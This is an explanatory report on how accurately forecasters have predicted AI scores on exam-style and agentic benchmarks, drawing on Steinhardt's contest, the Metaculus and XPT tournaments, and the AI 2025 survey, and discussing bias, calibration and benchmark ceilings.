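# Forecast errors on AI knowledge tests and on real-world agentic tasks

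## What forecast bias is, and how the two kinds of test differ

People who forecast AI progress usually predict the best score an AI system will get on a benchmark by a certain date. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a fixed way of marking. When the date arrives, anyone can compare the prediction with the result. Several groups have now collected such comparisons, and some sets of forecasts were too high while others were too low.

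In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt and his research group offered prizes for predicting the best score in mid-2022 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected 12.7%, but Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that the best score was 50.3%. In a later survey, respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, to be 88% at the end of 2025. The best system reached 80.9%, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that helped analyse the survey.

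The first group greatly underestimated AI performance, and the second somewhat overestimated it. MATH is an exam, while SWE-bench Verified requires an AI to find and fix faults in working code. Two forecasts are not enough to show that people underrate AI at exams and overrate it at practical tasks, because these two also differ in their year, their forecasters and how much scores could still rise.

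### Error, bias and calibration

A forecast states in advance what a quantity will be at a given date, either as a single number or as a range with a probability attached. It differs from a conditional projection, which holds only if some trend continues. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), which introduced MATH, contains a conditional projection. They calculated that if accuracy kept rising with model size at the rate they had seen, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reach 40%. They called that impractical and concluded that progress would need new algorithms. The 50.3% accuracy reached in 2022 therefore does not show that their calculation was wrong, though a reader who took it as a forecast would have been badly wrong.

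The signed error of a forecast is the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive error means progress was faster than predicted. The error was +37.6 percentage points for MATH and −7.1 for SWE-bench Verified. Forecast bias is an average signed error that remains above or below zero over many forecasts. Scatter is the spread of the errors around their average.

A forecaster can be unbiased and still overconfident. In an invented example, a forecaster predicts 50% on each of ten benchmarks and gives each prediction an 80% interval, a range that should contain the result eight times in ten. The interval runs from 45% to 55%. The results are 30, 38, 42, 47, 49, 51, 53, 58, 62 and 70. They average exactly 50, so the forecaster has no bias, but only four of the ten fall inside the interval, so the forecaster is overconfident. Widening the interval to run from 35% to 65% would fix this, because eight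 results lie in that range, but shifting the forecasts up or down would not. If every result were 15 points higher, the scatter would be the same but the bias would be +15, and adding 15 points to next year's forecasts would be sensible if the bias lasts.

This forecaster lacks calibration, which Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, define as statistical consistency between the forecast distributions and what happens. They distinguish it from sharpness, which is how narrow the distributions are, and say that a good forecaster's distributions are as narrow as they can be while staying calibrated.

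Telling bias from bad luck takes many forecasts. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) give the example of two tosses of a fair coin, where the chance of two heads is 0.25. A forecaster who believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 0.36 in every round, and is biased. Another forecaster hears the result of an unrelated toss, mistakes it for the first of the two, and says 0.5 if it was heads or 0 if it was tails. That forecaster is right on average, and the variation in the answers is noise because it has no connection with the outcome. It is hard, and perhaps impossible, to separate bias from noise using a single event. Scatter includes both noise and surprises that no forecaster had the information to foresee. When Satopää and colleagues applied their model to a multiyear geopolitical forecasting tournament, they found that noise reduction accounted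 for most of the improvement from all three methods of increasing accuracy, even training meant to remove bias. A forecaster's largest fault therefore may not be bias.

Counting forecasts can overstate the evidence. The 2025 survey covered five benchmarks, but Epoch AI notes that models' scores on them are quite correlated, so one technical advance can push all five errors the same way. Counting intervals raises a similar problem. On the SWE-bench Verified question, 87.0% of respondents' 80% intervals contained the result, compared with 57.7% on a question about AI companies' revenue. The second figure may reflect overconfidence, but every interval on that question was tested against the same outcome.

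Errors in percentage points cannot be used for quantities measured in dollars or hours, so a ratio is more useful for those. The pace multiplier is the actual speed of progress divided by the forecast speed. If a score is 20%, a forecaster expects it to reach 30% in a year, and it reaches 40%, the multiplier is 2. The starting point matters a good deal, because a jump in the score just before or just after people make their forecasts changes both the actual and the forecast speed.

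### Exams, agentic benchmarks and real work

A knowledge benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which a model answers without acting on anything outside itself. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a simple example, MMLU, which has 15,908 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and elementary mathematics. Random guessing would score 25%, and the largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9%. The paper estimates expert accuracy at about 89.8%, a figure based partly on educated guesses. The MATH benchmark requires more work per question, and a model may write out its reasoning, but a program marks only the final answer. The best model at the time scored 6.9%. On a sample of 20 problems, a doctoral student who dislikes mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist of the International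 Mathematical Olympiad got 90%.

In an agentic task, an AI takes many steps with tools, such as a terminal or a browser, to reach a goal. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual loop. The model reads its memory and issues a command, which runs on a real operating system. The output goes back into the memory before the model chooses its next command. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or runs out of turns. With this feedback, the model can notice a mistake and recover, or it can build many further steps on the mistake.

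With tools, the score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into prompts, software and computing to get a model's best performance. Zhang and colleagues tried four versions of the software around the model and found that adding web search or a fuller terminal helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet but hurt GPT-4o. Anyone forecasting an agentic score must therefore predict the ingenuity of testers as well as the ability of models. Elicitation affects exam scores too. In the original MATH experiments, letting models write out their steps before answering lowered their accuracy, but later models depend on writing out their steps.

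Real-world tasks are those that someone wants done for their own sake. Success depends on whether users or clients are satisfied, or on how events turn out, and there is seldom a marking scheme. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes a biologist whose work includes looking at slides and deciding whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only resembles one. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily learn to do this. Patel answers that every laboratory prepares slides differently, that a job involves hundreds of such small judgements, and that nobody will build a training programme for each. Epoch AI draws a similar line between benchmark tasks in AI research, which are "clean" and give quick feedback, and actual research, which involves millions of lines of code and many jobs in progress at once. SWE-bench Verified takes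 its problems from real projects, but it is still a test because someone has already selected the problems and removed the faulty ones.

Two of the benchmarks fit this scheme awkwardly. FrontierMath counts as a knowledge benchmark because its answers are fixed, but Epoch AI, which built it, says its problems take specialist mathematicians hours or even days and require long chains of exact reasoning. Cybench is an agentic benchmark whose agents run commands for many turns, on problems that took the fastest human team anywhere from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours, but success means producing a secret string of characters, which a program checks. Both benchmarks consist of verifiable tasks, meaning that a computer can quickly tell success from failure. AI companies train models heavily on such tasks, so the distinction that matters for forecasting may be between verifiable tasks, which include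 exams and many agentic benchmarks, and unverifiable ones.

| Test | Contents | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions | Knowledge |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | Knowledge |
| FrontierMath | Hundreds of original problems, up to research level | Knowledge, with long reasoning |
| Something Something v2 | Video recognition | Vision, with fixed answers |
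| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognition of images that an adversary has altered to cause mistakes | Vision, with fixed answers |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 problems from Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code | Agentic |
| Cybench | 40 tasks from professional-level hacking competitions | Agentic |
| OSWorld | 361 simple computer jobs, such as adding page numbers to a document | Agentic |
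| RE-Bench | Seven open-ended machine learning problems, on a scale where 0 is the starting code and 1 a strong human solution | Agentic |
| METR's task suite | Software tasks that take a human expert between a second and about 20 hours | Agentic |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | One score combining 37 benchmarks | Mixed |

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses its task suite to estimate a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

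The tests also differ in their ceilings, which affects forecasts. A test is saturated when scores are so close to the highest achievable score that it no longer separates models. That score is often below 100% because tests contain mistakes. In June 2026, FrontierMath's makers released an update that addressed errors in 42% of its problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. For SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI estimates that perhaps 5% to 10% of the problems are flawed, and found that the models it had run had together solved 87% of them at least once.

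The record score on a test cannot fall, so a forecast can be too high by at most its distance from the starting score, and too low by at most its distance from 100%. The MATH forecast of 12.7%, made when the record was 6.9%, could have been at most 5.8 points too high but up to 87.3 points too low. The SWE-bench Verified forecast of 88% could have been at most 12 points too low. Part of the contrast between the two famous misses therefore comes from these limits, which were set before the results were known.

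### The hypothesis and its versions

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster of AI progress who now works at METR, stated the idea most clearly in January 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She called it conventional wisdom that people underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate usefulness in the real world. She made the opposite errors in her own forecasts for 2025, registered in December 2024. She was too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath, and too low on revenue. She expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach about $17 billion, and the survey's organisers put it at $30.5 billion. Cotra suspects that the organisers' starting figure was too low, which would make her revenue error smaller. She also recalls making the conventional mistake in earlier years, but she wrote down no clear predictions that could confirm it.

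Other forecasters support parts of the claim. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that he and the experts he had talked to underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. Patel wrote that models become more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect human-level AI soon, but more useful at the rate predicted by people who expect it late. This implies that the first group was about right on benchmarks, so his claim is weaker than it sounds. By contrast, AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* summarises the 2025 survey's forecasts as about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue growth.

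These statements do not all compare the same things. Cotra contrasts tests with usefulness, and her tests include both exams and agentic tasks. Four of the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey are agentic. In testable form, the hypothesis is that forecasts of knowledge benchmarks have a positive average signed error and forecasts of agentic tasks a negative one, and that the gap persists when the same people make both forecasts in the same period. Revenue is only indirect evidence, because what customers pay depends on prices and habits as well as on what models can do.

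### Why the direction of the error matters

AI companies' safety policies define dangerous capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. OpenAI's 2023 framework, for example, set its "high" level for biological and similar weapons partly at the point where a model gives people with only basic training meaningfully improved help that enables them to create a threat. This kind of threshold concerns uplift, or how much better people do a task with AI than without it. The people who prepare the safeguards need an estimate of when a model will reach the threshold.

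Suppose that estimate is 24 months. If the threshold behaves like an exam on which progress runs at twice the forecast speed, the pace multiplier is 2 and the real date is 12 months away. If it behaves like an agentic task on which progress runs at 0.8 of the forecast speed, the date is 30 months away. Planners may adjust the estimate with a correction factor, a number fitted to past errors. A planner who applies the factor for agentic tasks to a threshold that behaves like an exam could have safeguards ready 18 months late. The opposite mistake costs money and delays useful products, but the safeguards are ready before the capability arrives.

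Cotra has faced this choice with her own forecasts. In January 2026 she gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of the year, and other forecasters told her this seemed a bit high. Within weeks, a new model's results on software tasks made her time-horizon forecast look too low, and she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that 10% seemed about right again. By August she judged that AI was reaching her 2026 milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Even so, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she was reluctant to raise her probabilities for extreme outcomes "mechanically". She had chosen the milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and easily specified tasks are also easier for AI.

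## Tournament forecasts of exam-style tests

In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same questions, and the organizers reward accuracy and pool the answers. Most scored forecasts of exam-style tests come from tournaments. Participants usually give a probability distribution instead of a single number, so once the result is known, anyone can check how likely they thought it was.

### The 2021 contest

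Steinhardt's contest opened in August 2021 on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Participants predicted the best score any AI system would have on MATH, MMLU and two vision tests on 30 June in each of the next four years. Between 60 and 70 people took part. Each test had $5,000 in prizes over the four years, or about $20 per person for each forecast.

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Signed error (points) | Place in the forecast distribution |
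|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | Above the 90% interval |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | Above the 90% interval |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | Towards the top, inside the interval |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | Towards the bottom, inside the interval |

Two of the four results fell outside the 90% intervals, both above them. The vision tests also have fixed answers, but the errors on them were small and in opposite directions, so fixed answers do not guarantee a large underprediction. Both large misses were on tests of language models, where a single advance can raise both scores. Steinhardt found the slow progress on adversarial CIFAR-10 somewhat worrying because that test measures resistance to deliberate attack, which matters for safety. The result differed from the forecast by 3.8 points and was inside the forecast range,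 so it only weakly supports that worry.

Hypermind's software capped the width of the distributions, which made some intervals narrower than participants' actual doubt warranted. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who took part, complained about the cap at the time and later estimated its effect on his own forecasts. On MATH, he had not used all the width available, and he thought it 90% likely that the result would have exceeded his 95th percentile even without a cap. On MMLU, he gave a 40% chance that being able to set a wider distribution would have brought the result inside his 90% interval. The MMLU miss is therefore weaker evidence of overconfidence than the MATH miss, but the cap does not explain why the central forecasts were too low.

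As a check on the software, Steinhardt also had a separate MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, who used a tool without the cap. He had paid about $2,500 for it. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

The MATH error depends heavily on the timing of one paper. Cotra and Piper (2023) point out in *Language models surprised us* that the 50.3% came from a paper on Google's Minerva model, published just before the deadline. The best published score until then was about 7%, so if Google had published a few days later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

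But the delay would not have helped the forecasters for long. In 2021 they had predicted 21% for June 2023, 31% for June 2024 and 52% for June 2025. The record in June 2023 was 69.6%, so AI systems had passed the 2025 forecast two years early.

Nobody knows whether AI researchers would have done better in 2021, because hardly any of them wrote down a forecast. Steinhardt was surprised that the crowd expected 52% on MATH by 2025, and was not sure his own range would have reached 50%. He believed that most of his colleagues expected even less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, states that the contest showed both experts and superforecasters systematically underestimating progress. The evidence for this claim about experts in the first year is Steinhardt's comments about himself and his impressions from informal conversations.

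### Forecasts made after the first surprise

In July 2022, after an hour's work with his research group, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, which he explained in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022). The record on MATH had risen by about 2.9 points a month. At that rate it would reach 85% by June 2023. But on other benchmarks, slower gains had usually followed a sudden jump, so he guessed that progress would continue at 60% of the earlier rate, which gave 71%. He got the same figure by listing possible improvements to Minerva and adding up their likely effects.

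He then settled on a median of 73%, partly because the crowd forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, was 74%. He also noted that he had underestimated progress before, so perhaps he should aim higher. This informal correction did not help him on MATH, where his forecast turned out slightly too high.

| Forecaster | MATH median | Signed error (points) | MMLU median | Signed error (points) |
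|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | 64.1% | +5.5 | 72.5% | +13.9 |
| Steinhardt | 73% | −3.4 | 82% | +4.4 |
| Metaculus | 74% | −4.4 | 83% | +3.4 |
| *Result* | *69.6%* | | *86.4%* | |

The Metaculus figure for MMLU comes from a reader's comment on *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, and the Hypermind medians date from July, about a month before that contest closed. The crowds were small. Metaculus's *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), for example, had 60 forecasters in the three years it was open.

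Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd overestimated the MATH result and underestimated the MMLU result, while Hypermind's forecasters underestimated both. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt placed the MATH result at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither should have surprised him much. He thought Hypermind's MATH forecast was better than his because its distribution was narrower and still contained the result.

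On MMLU, the result was far outside Hypermind's forecast distribution. The record rose by 18.9 points, while Hypermind's median implied a rise of 5.0, so the pace multiplier was almost 4. Steinhardt had publicly warned that this median looked too low. He calculated that a model combining the strengths of two existing models would already score 74.2%. Hypermind's forecasters had another month to respond after his warning. One participant later asked whether the pooled forecast still included entries from 2021 that nobody had updated, which would have lowered it.

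Steinhardt also assessed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest with AI experts and superforecasters. Participants had forecast scores for 2024, so he used Metaculus's August 2023 forecast in place of the actual results. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the 2024 MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance for MMLU. The chances of exceeding the AI experts' 95th percentile were 15% for MATH and 30% for MMLU. A well-calibrated 95th percentile has only a 5% chance of being exceeded. He concluded that the superforecasters' forecasts were probably too low, and that the experts had reasonable medians but gave too little probability to extreme scores.

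In an early stage of that tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%. Steinhardt attributed this to them missing Minerva, which came out around the time their first forecasts were due. Experts may have looked better partly because they heard about Minerva sooner.

These differences in direction are real, but the sign of a small error can depend on the rules for which results count. The paper behind the 69.6% on MATH also described a method that added about 10 points, which Steinhardt excluded because its training used data that the contest rules did not allow. If he had accepted it, the result would have been about 80%, and all three forecasts in the table would have been too low on both tests. Readers also disagreed about whether the 84.3% that GPT-4 scored in August 2023, using a tool for running code, should count towards later years. The first-year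 MATH error is too big for such rules to reverse, though a slightly later paper would have reversed it.

The 2025 review *The AI Risk Spectrum* says forecasters underpredicted progress again in the second year. But its figures include a MATH result at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, which means he slightly overpredicted.

Steinhardt suggested two reasons why experts did better in the second year than he had expected. People who register a forecast may be those most likely to be right, and people think more carefully about a written forecast with money attached than about a casual remark.

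### Benchmarks compared with other measures of progress

A larger set of forecasts comes from 111 questions about AI progress that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) used the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023 to look for bias. Some questions were about scores on text and image benchmarks. Others were about computing power, the number of new research papers in a subfield, or economic measures such as the market value of technology companies.

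Errors in points, papers and dollars have no common unit, so Prieto looked at where each outcome fell in the crowd's distribution. If the crowd gives a 90% chance that a score will be below 60, and the score is exactly 60, the outcome's position is 0.9, which means the crowd expected slower progress. A position of 0.1 would mean the crowd expected faster progress. Prieto reversed the scale for measures on which a lower number means faster progress.

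A single position of 0.9 is weak evidence of a poor forecast, because even a perfect forecaster gets a position that high or higher one time in ten. Over many questions, a perfect forecaster's positions spread evenly between 0 and 1. Bunching towards 1 means the forecasts were too low, and bunching towards 0 means they were too high. Bunching at both ends means the distributions were too narrow. With enough questions, the method can therefore separate bias from overconfidence.

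Across all 69 questions, Prieto found no evidence of bias, as the results' positions in the forecast distributions did not differ significantly from an even spread. When he divided the questions by category, benchmark results tended to fall high in the distributions, while results for computing power and paper counts tended to fall low. The economic results were slightly low, but not by enough to rule out chance. The gap between benchmarks and the other categories was statistically significant, though this was less certain for the economic questions.

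This can be hard to see in the pooled data because opposite biases cancel. In a hypothetical case, ten benchmark results lie evenly between 0.5 and 1, and ten results on computing and papers lie evenly between 0 and 0.5. Together, the twenty positions cover the full range evenly, as a perfect forecaster's would, even though the crowd was too low on every benchmark and too high on everything else. Someone who checked only the pooled results would not correct either kind of forecast.

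Prieto suggested that the pattern may arise because AI improves surprisingly fast on well-defined tests, while the attention it receives and its effects on the world lag behind. But he gave reasons to doubt that his measures could show this. The computing questions relied partly on the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers. Most of these machines run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest have no graphics processors, the chips companies usually use to train AI. A count of papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, or very soon afterwards.

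The analysis is good evidence that this crowd underpredicted benchmarks between 2019 and 2023, but much weaker evidence that the crowd overpredicted elsewhere. It has no category for agentic tasks. Forecasters can overestimate supercomputer capacity, which is an input to research, without misjudging what AI agents can do.

The crowd's forecasts were biased, and they also understated how far outcomes could fall below the median. When a forecast was too high, the outcome was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. For a calibrated forecaster, the second range should contain four times as many outcomes as the first. The crowd's average score was only slightly better than the score from treating every value in the permitted range as equally likely. Having more forecasters or less time between forecast and outcome made no detectable difference.

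Metaculus forecasters had not always underestimated AI progress. Prieto cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. He also checked 34 questions from an earlier series, answered by leading Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts, and found no bias in either direction.

### Experts and superforecasters in the persuasion tournament

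The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It recruited 169 people, including superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Participants worked alone and then in teams, revising their forecasts and written arguments over four stages. The organisers rewarded accuracy and also paid for arguments that made other people more accurate, as Hadshar explains in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* For questions about the distant future, which nobody could score soon, participants could earn money by predicting others' forecasts.

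Persuasion changed few people's minds, even among the most active participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. A reader commented there that 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out, so the experts who stayed may not be typical. Some questions also had very few specialists. For example, only nine AI experts forecast when advanced AI would arrive.

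By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Three were about language models' scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension on long passages). Another was about when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to these outcomes.

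| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| *Average* | *9.7%* | *24.6%* |

Over many tests, unbiased forecasters would give an average probability of about 50% to scores at least as high as those achieved. The experts' average was well below that, and the superforecasters' was much further below. The experts' 43.5% for QuALITY was hardly an error, but their 8.6% for the Olympiad was a clear error. The Olympiad differs from the other tests, though, because contestants write full proofs that human judges mark.

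Better language models raised all four results, and participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Still, the outcome supports Steinhardt's provisional 2023 judgement that the experts had forecast these tests better than the superforecasters.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as machines actually captured. A general tendency to expect slow technological progress therefore cannot explain their errors on AI.

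Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did worse than a rule that predicted no change and one that extended the existing trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. But the record score on MATH had already risen from 50.3% to 69.6% within a year, so simple rules that do well across a mixed tournament can still fail on its AI questions.

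### Recent forecasts and an early proof

The institute's later project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, surveys people every month instead of once. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. For questions about quantities, participants give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile, so the organisers can later score their uncertainty as well as their central forecast. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

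One of the panel's early results resembles those of 2022. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The error for 2026 is therefore at least 19 points. A reader pointed out that this version of the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. The four best earlier models had solved only one each, and three different problems in total. Each problem is worth almost seven points, so a modest improvement in ability can produce a large jump in the score.

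The panel's most ambitious mathematical question went beyond any exam and asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute named these seven problems in 2000 as the most important unsolved questions in mathematics, and mathematicians had solved only one when the panel began. The median expert put the chance of AI solving or substantially helping to solve another at 60%, but a quarter of the experts put it above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%.

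In November 2026, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used the company's AI, Claude, to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize Problem about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it that month in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Planned Obsolescence recorded that several AI systems had achieved perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad four months earlier. Proving an open conjecture is research rather than an exam, but a computer can check the proof as reliably as it can check exam answers.

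The panel's experts gave the event a 60% chance of happening by 2040, and it happened about fourteen years before that date. Under ordinary scoring rules, their forecast scores better than 50% would have, so it is not an underprediction merely because the event came early. It could be faulted only on timing, but the 60% covers the whole period to 2040 and doesn't specify how the chance is spread over those years.

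If the chance was the same every year, the panel's 60% chance of a proof within fifteen years amounts to about 6% a year, or about 7% over the first fifteen months. If the true yearly chance was double the panel's estimate, the chance of a proof within those fifteen months would be about 14%. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely before the early proof should now think it about twice as likely that the panel's estimate was too low as that it was right.

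That is some evidence of bias, but much less than the fourteen-year gap suggests. The evidence would be stronger if the experts had put most of the probability in the 2030s, as people who expect AI to keep improving might. By the same calculation, an expert who said 81% would have given the early proof a chance of about 13%, compared with 3% for one who said 30%. The early proof was therefore about four times as likely under the first forecast as under the second, though we can't conclude from it that 81% was the right number.

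A lack of events can mislead in the opposite direction. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, considers an event that has a 2% chance each year and so takes fifty years on average to occur. If the event doesn't happen for decades, a forecaster who correctly says 2% can have a worse record over that time than one who says almost 0%.

The Riemann question is also a selected example, because the proof made it famous, while long-range questions on which nothing has happened yet attract little comment. A fair test would count how many of the events in all the panel's long-range questions happened in the first year or two, and compare that count with the number the experts' probabilities implied.

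## Survey and model forecasts of agent benchmarks

The early tournaments included questions about exams, images and supercomputers, but hardly any about AI agents. By late 2024 researchers had built several agentic benchmarks, and people had begun to forecast scores on them.

### The AI 2025 survey

AI Digest, which explains AI to general readers, ran a survey with AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Respondents could skip any question. They predicted the best scores at the end of 2025 on four agentic benchmarks and on FrontierMath, along with AI companies' revenue, public concern about AI and the risk levels OpenAI would report for its models.

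The respondents selected themselves. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, according to Epoch AI, and *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* adds that some may have been followers of Cotra and other researchers who shared their forecasts. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but 80% of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. They tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than the other half but were about equally accurate. A more typical group would probably have given lower forecasts, so the survey can't show how well people in general predict AI progress.

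In this table, the figures in brackets are the starting scores after OpenAI announced its o3 model, partway through the survey.

| Test | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 points |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
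| FrontierMath | 2.0% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |

Only one of the first four errors is negative, though most should be if people overestimate agents. The three agentic tests scored in percentages have an average error of +8.5 points. The median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, the only test with fixed answers. Scores rose faster than the median respondent expected on Cybench (about 1.7 times as fast), OSWorld (1.4 times) and RE-Bench (1.1 times). On SWE-bench Verified, they rose at about 0.8 times the expected pace if the starting score was 55%, and below 0.6 times if it was 71.7%.

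Two of the outcomes are approximate. The RE-Bench question covered seven tasks, but the score of 1.13 comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of them, and Epoch AI thinks newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages, so scores from different months are hard to compare. Epoch AI first reported the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast error.

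Although the Cybench forecast missed by 20 points, 70% of the 130 respondents who gave a valid 80% interval for that question had the result inside it. The share was 76.5% for FrontierMath and about 86% for RE-Bench and OSWorld. These respondents were therefore not badly overconfident about benchmarks.

Cotra, who finished third, overestimated the results on all four agentic tests, while the median respondent underestimated them on three. They answered the same questions in the same weeks, so the direction of the error depends on the forecaster as well as the kind of task.

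### Forecasts before and after o3

In December 2024, about three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3 and reported that it had solved about a quarter of the FrontierMath problems. The previous record was 2%. People who had already answered gave a median forecast for the end of 2025 that was about 30 points below the final result, which puts it near 11%. The record passed that forecast before the end of 2024. People who answered after the announcement gave a median about 10 points too high.

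The overall median of 40% lies between those two. Its accuracy depended a lot on the mix of early and late forecasts. AI Futures Project counts 138 people on the leaderboard who forecast before o3 and 275 who forecast after it. If the survey had closed in mid-December, it would have underpredicted the score on a mathematics test by almost as much as the first-year error on MATH. If it had opened in January, it would have overpredicted the score moderately.

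Part of that overprediction may come from comparing scores measured by different organizations. The 24% starting score was an estimate based on OpenAI's own tests, while Epoch AI measured the final 40.7%. Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was 18.7%, so by its measurements the record rose by 22 points after o3 instead of about 17. OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions.

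Epoch AI's analyst made the same mistake as the later respondents. In May 2025, the analyst expected a score clearly above 50% by the end of the year and thought 75% would have been a reasonable forecast. About a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could solve most graduate-level problems should have scored close to 75%. But those levels turned out not to predict well which problems AI could solve.

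All five results come from one year, when companies were rapidly improving reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A second year of forecasts would help show whether the errors reflect a lasting bias or came from those improvements. AI Futures Project and AI Digest ran a similar survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January, but as of early December they do not appear to have published its median forecasts or any interim results.

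### Why the Cybench and SWE-bench forecasts missed

A few dozen respondents explained their answers. Epoch AI found two common reasons for forecasts that were too low on Cybench. Some respondents argued that the tasks were very hard, and they did not extrapolate the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because the scores would attract more scrutiny, so their forecasts were as much about what companies would publish as about what models could do.

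For SWE-bench Verified, respondents argued that reasoning models suited coding tasks and that companies worked hard to raise this score. Some also argued that scores usually climb quickly to the top of a benchmark once they pass the middle. Epoch AI considers these arguments broadly correct and is puzzled that scores did not get closer to 90%.

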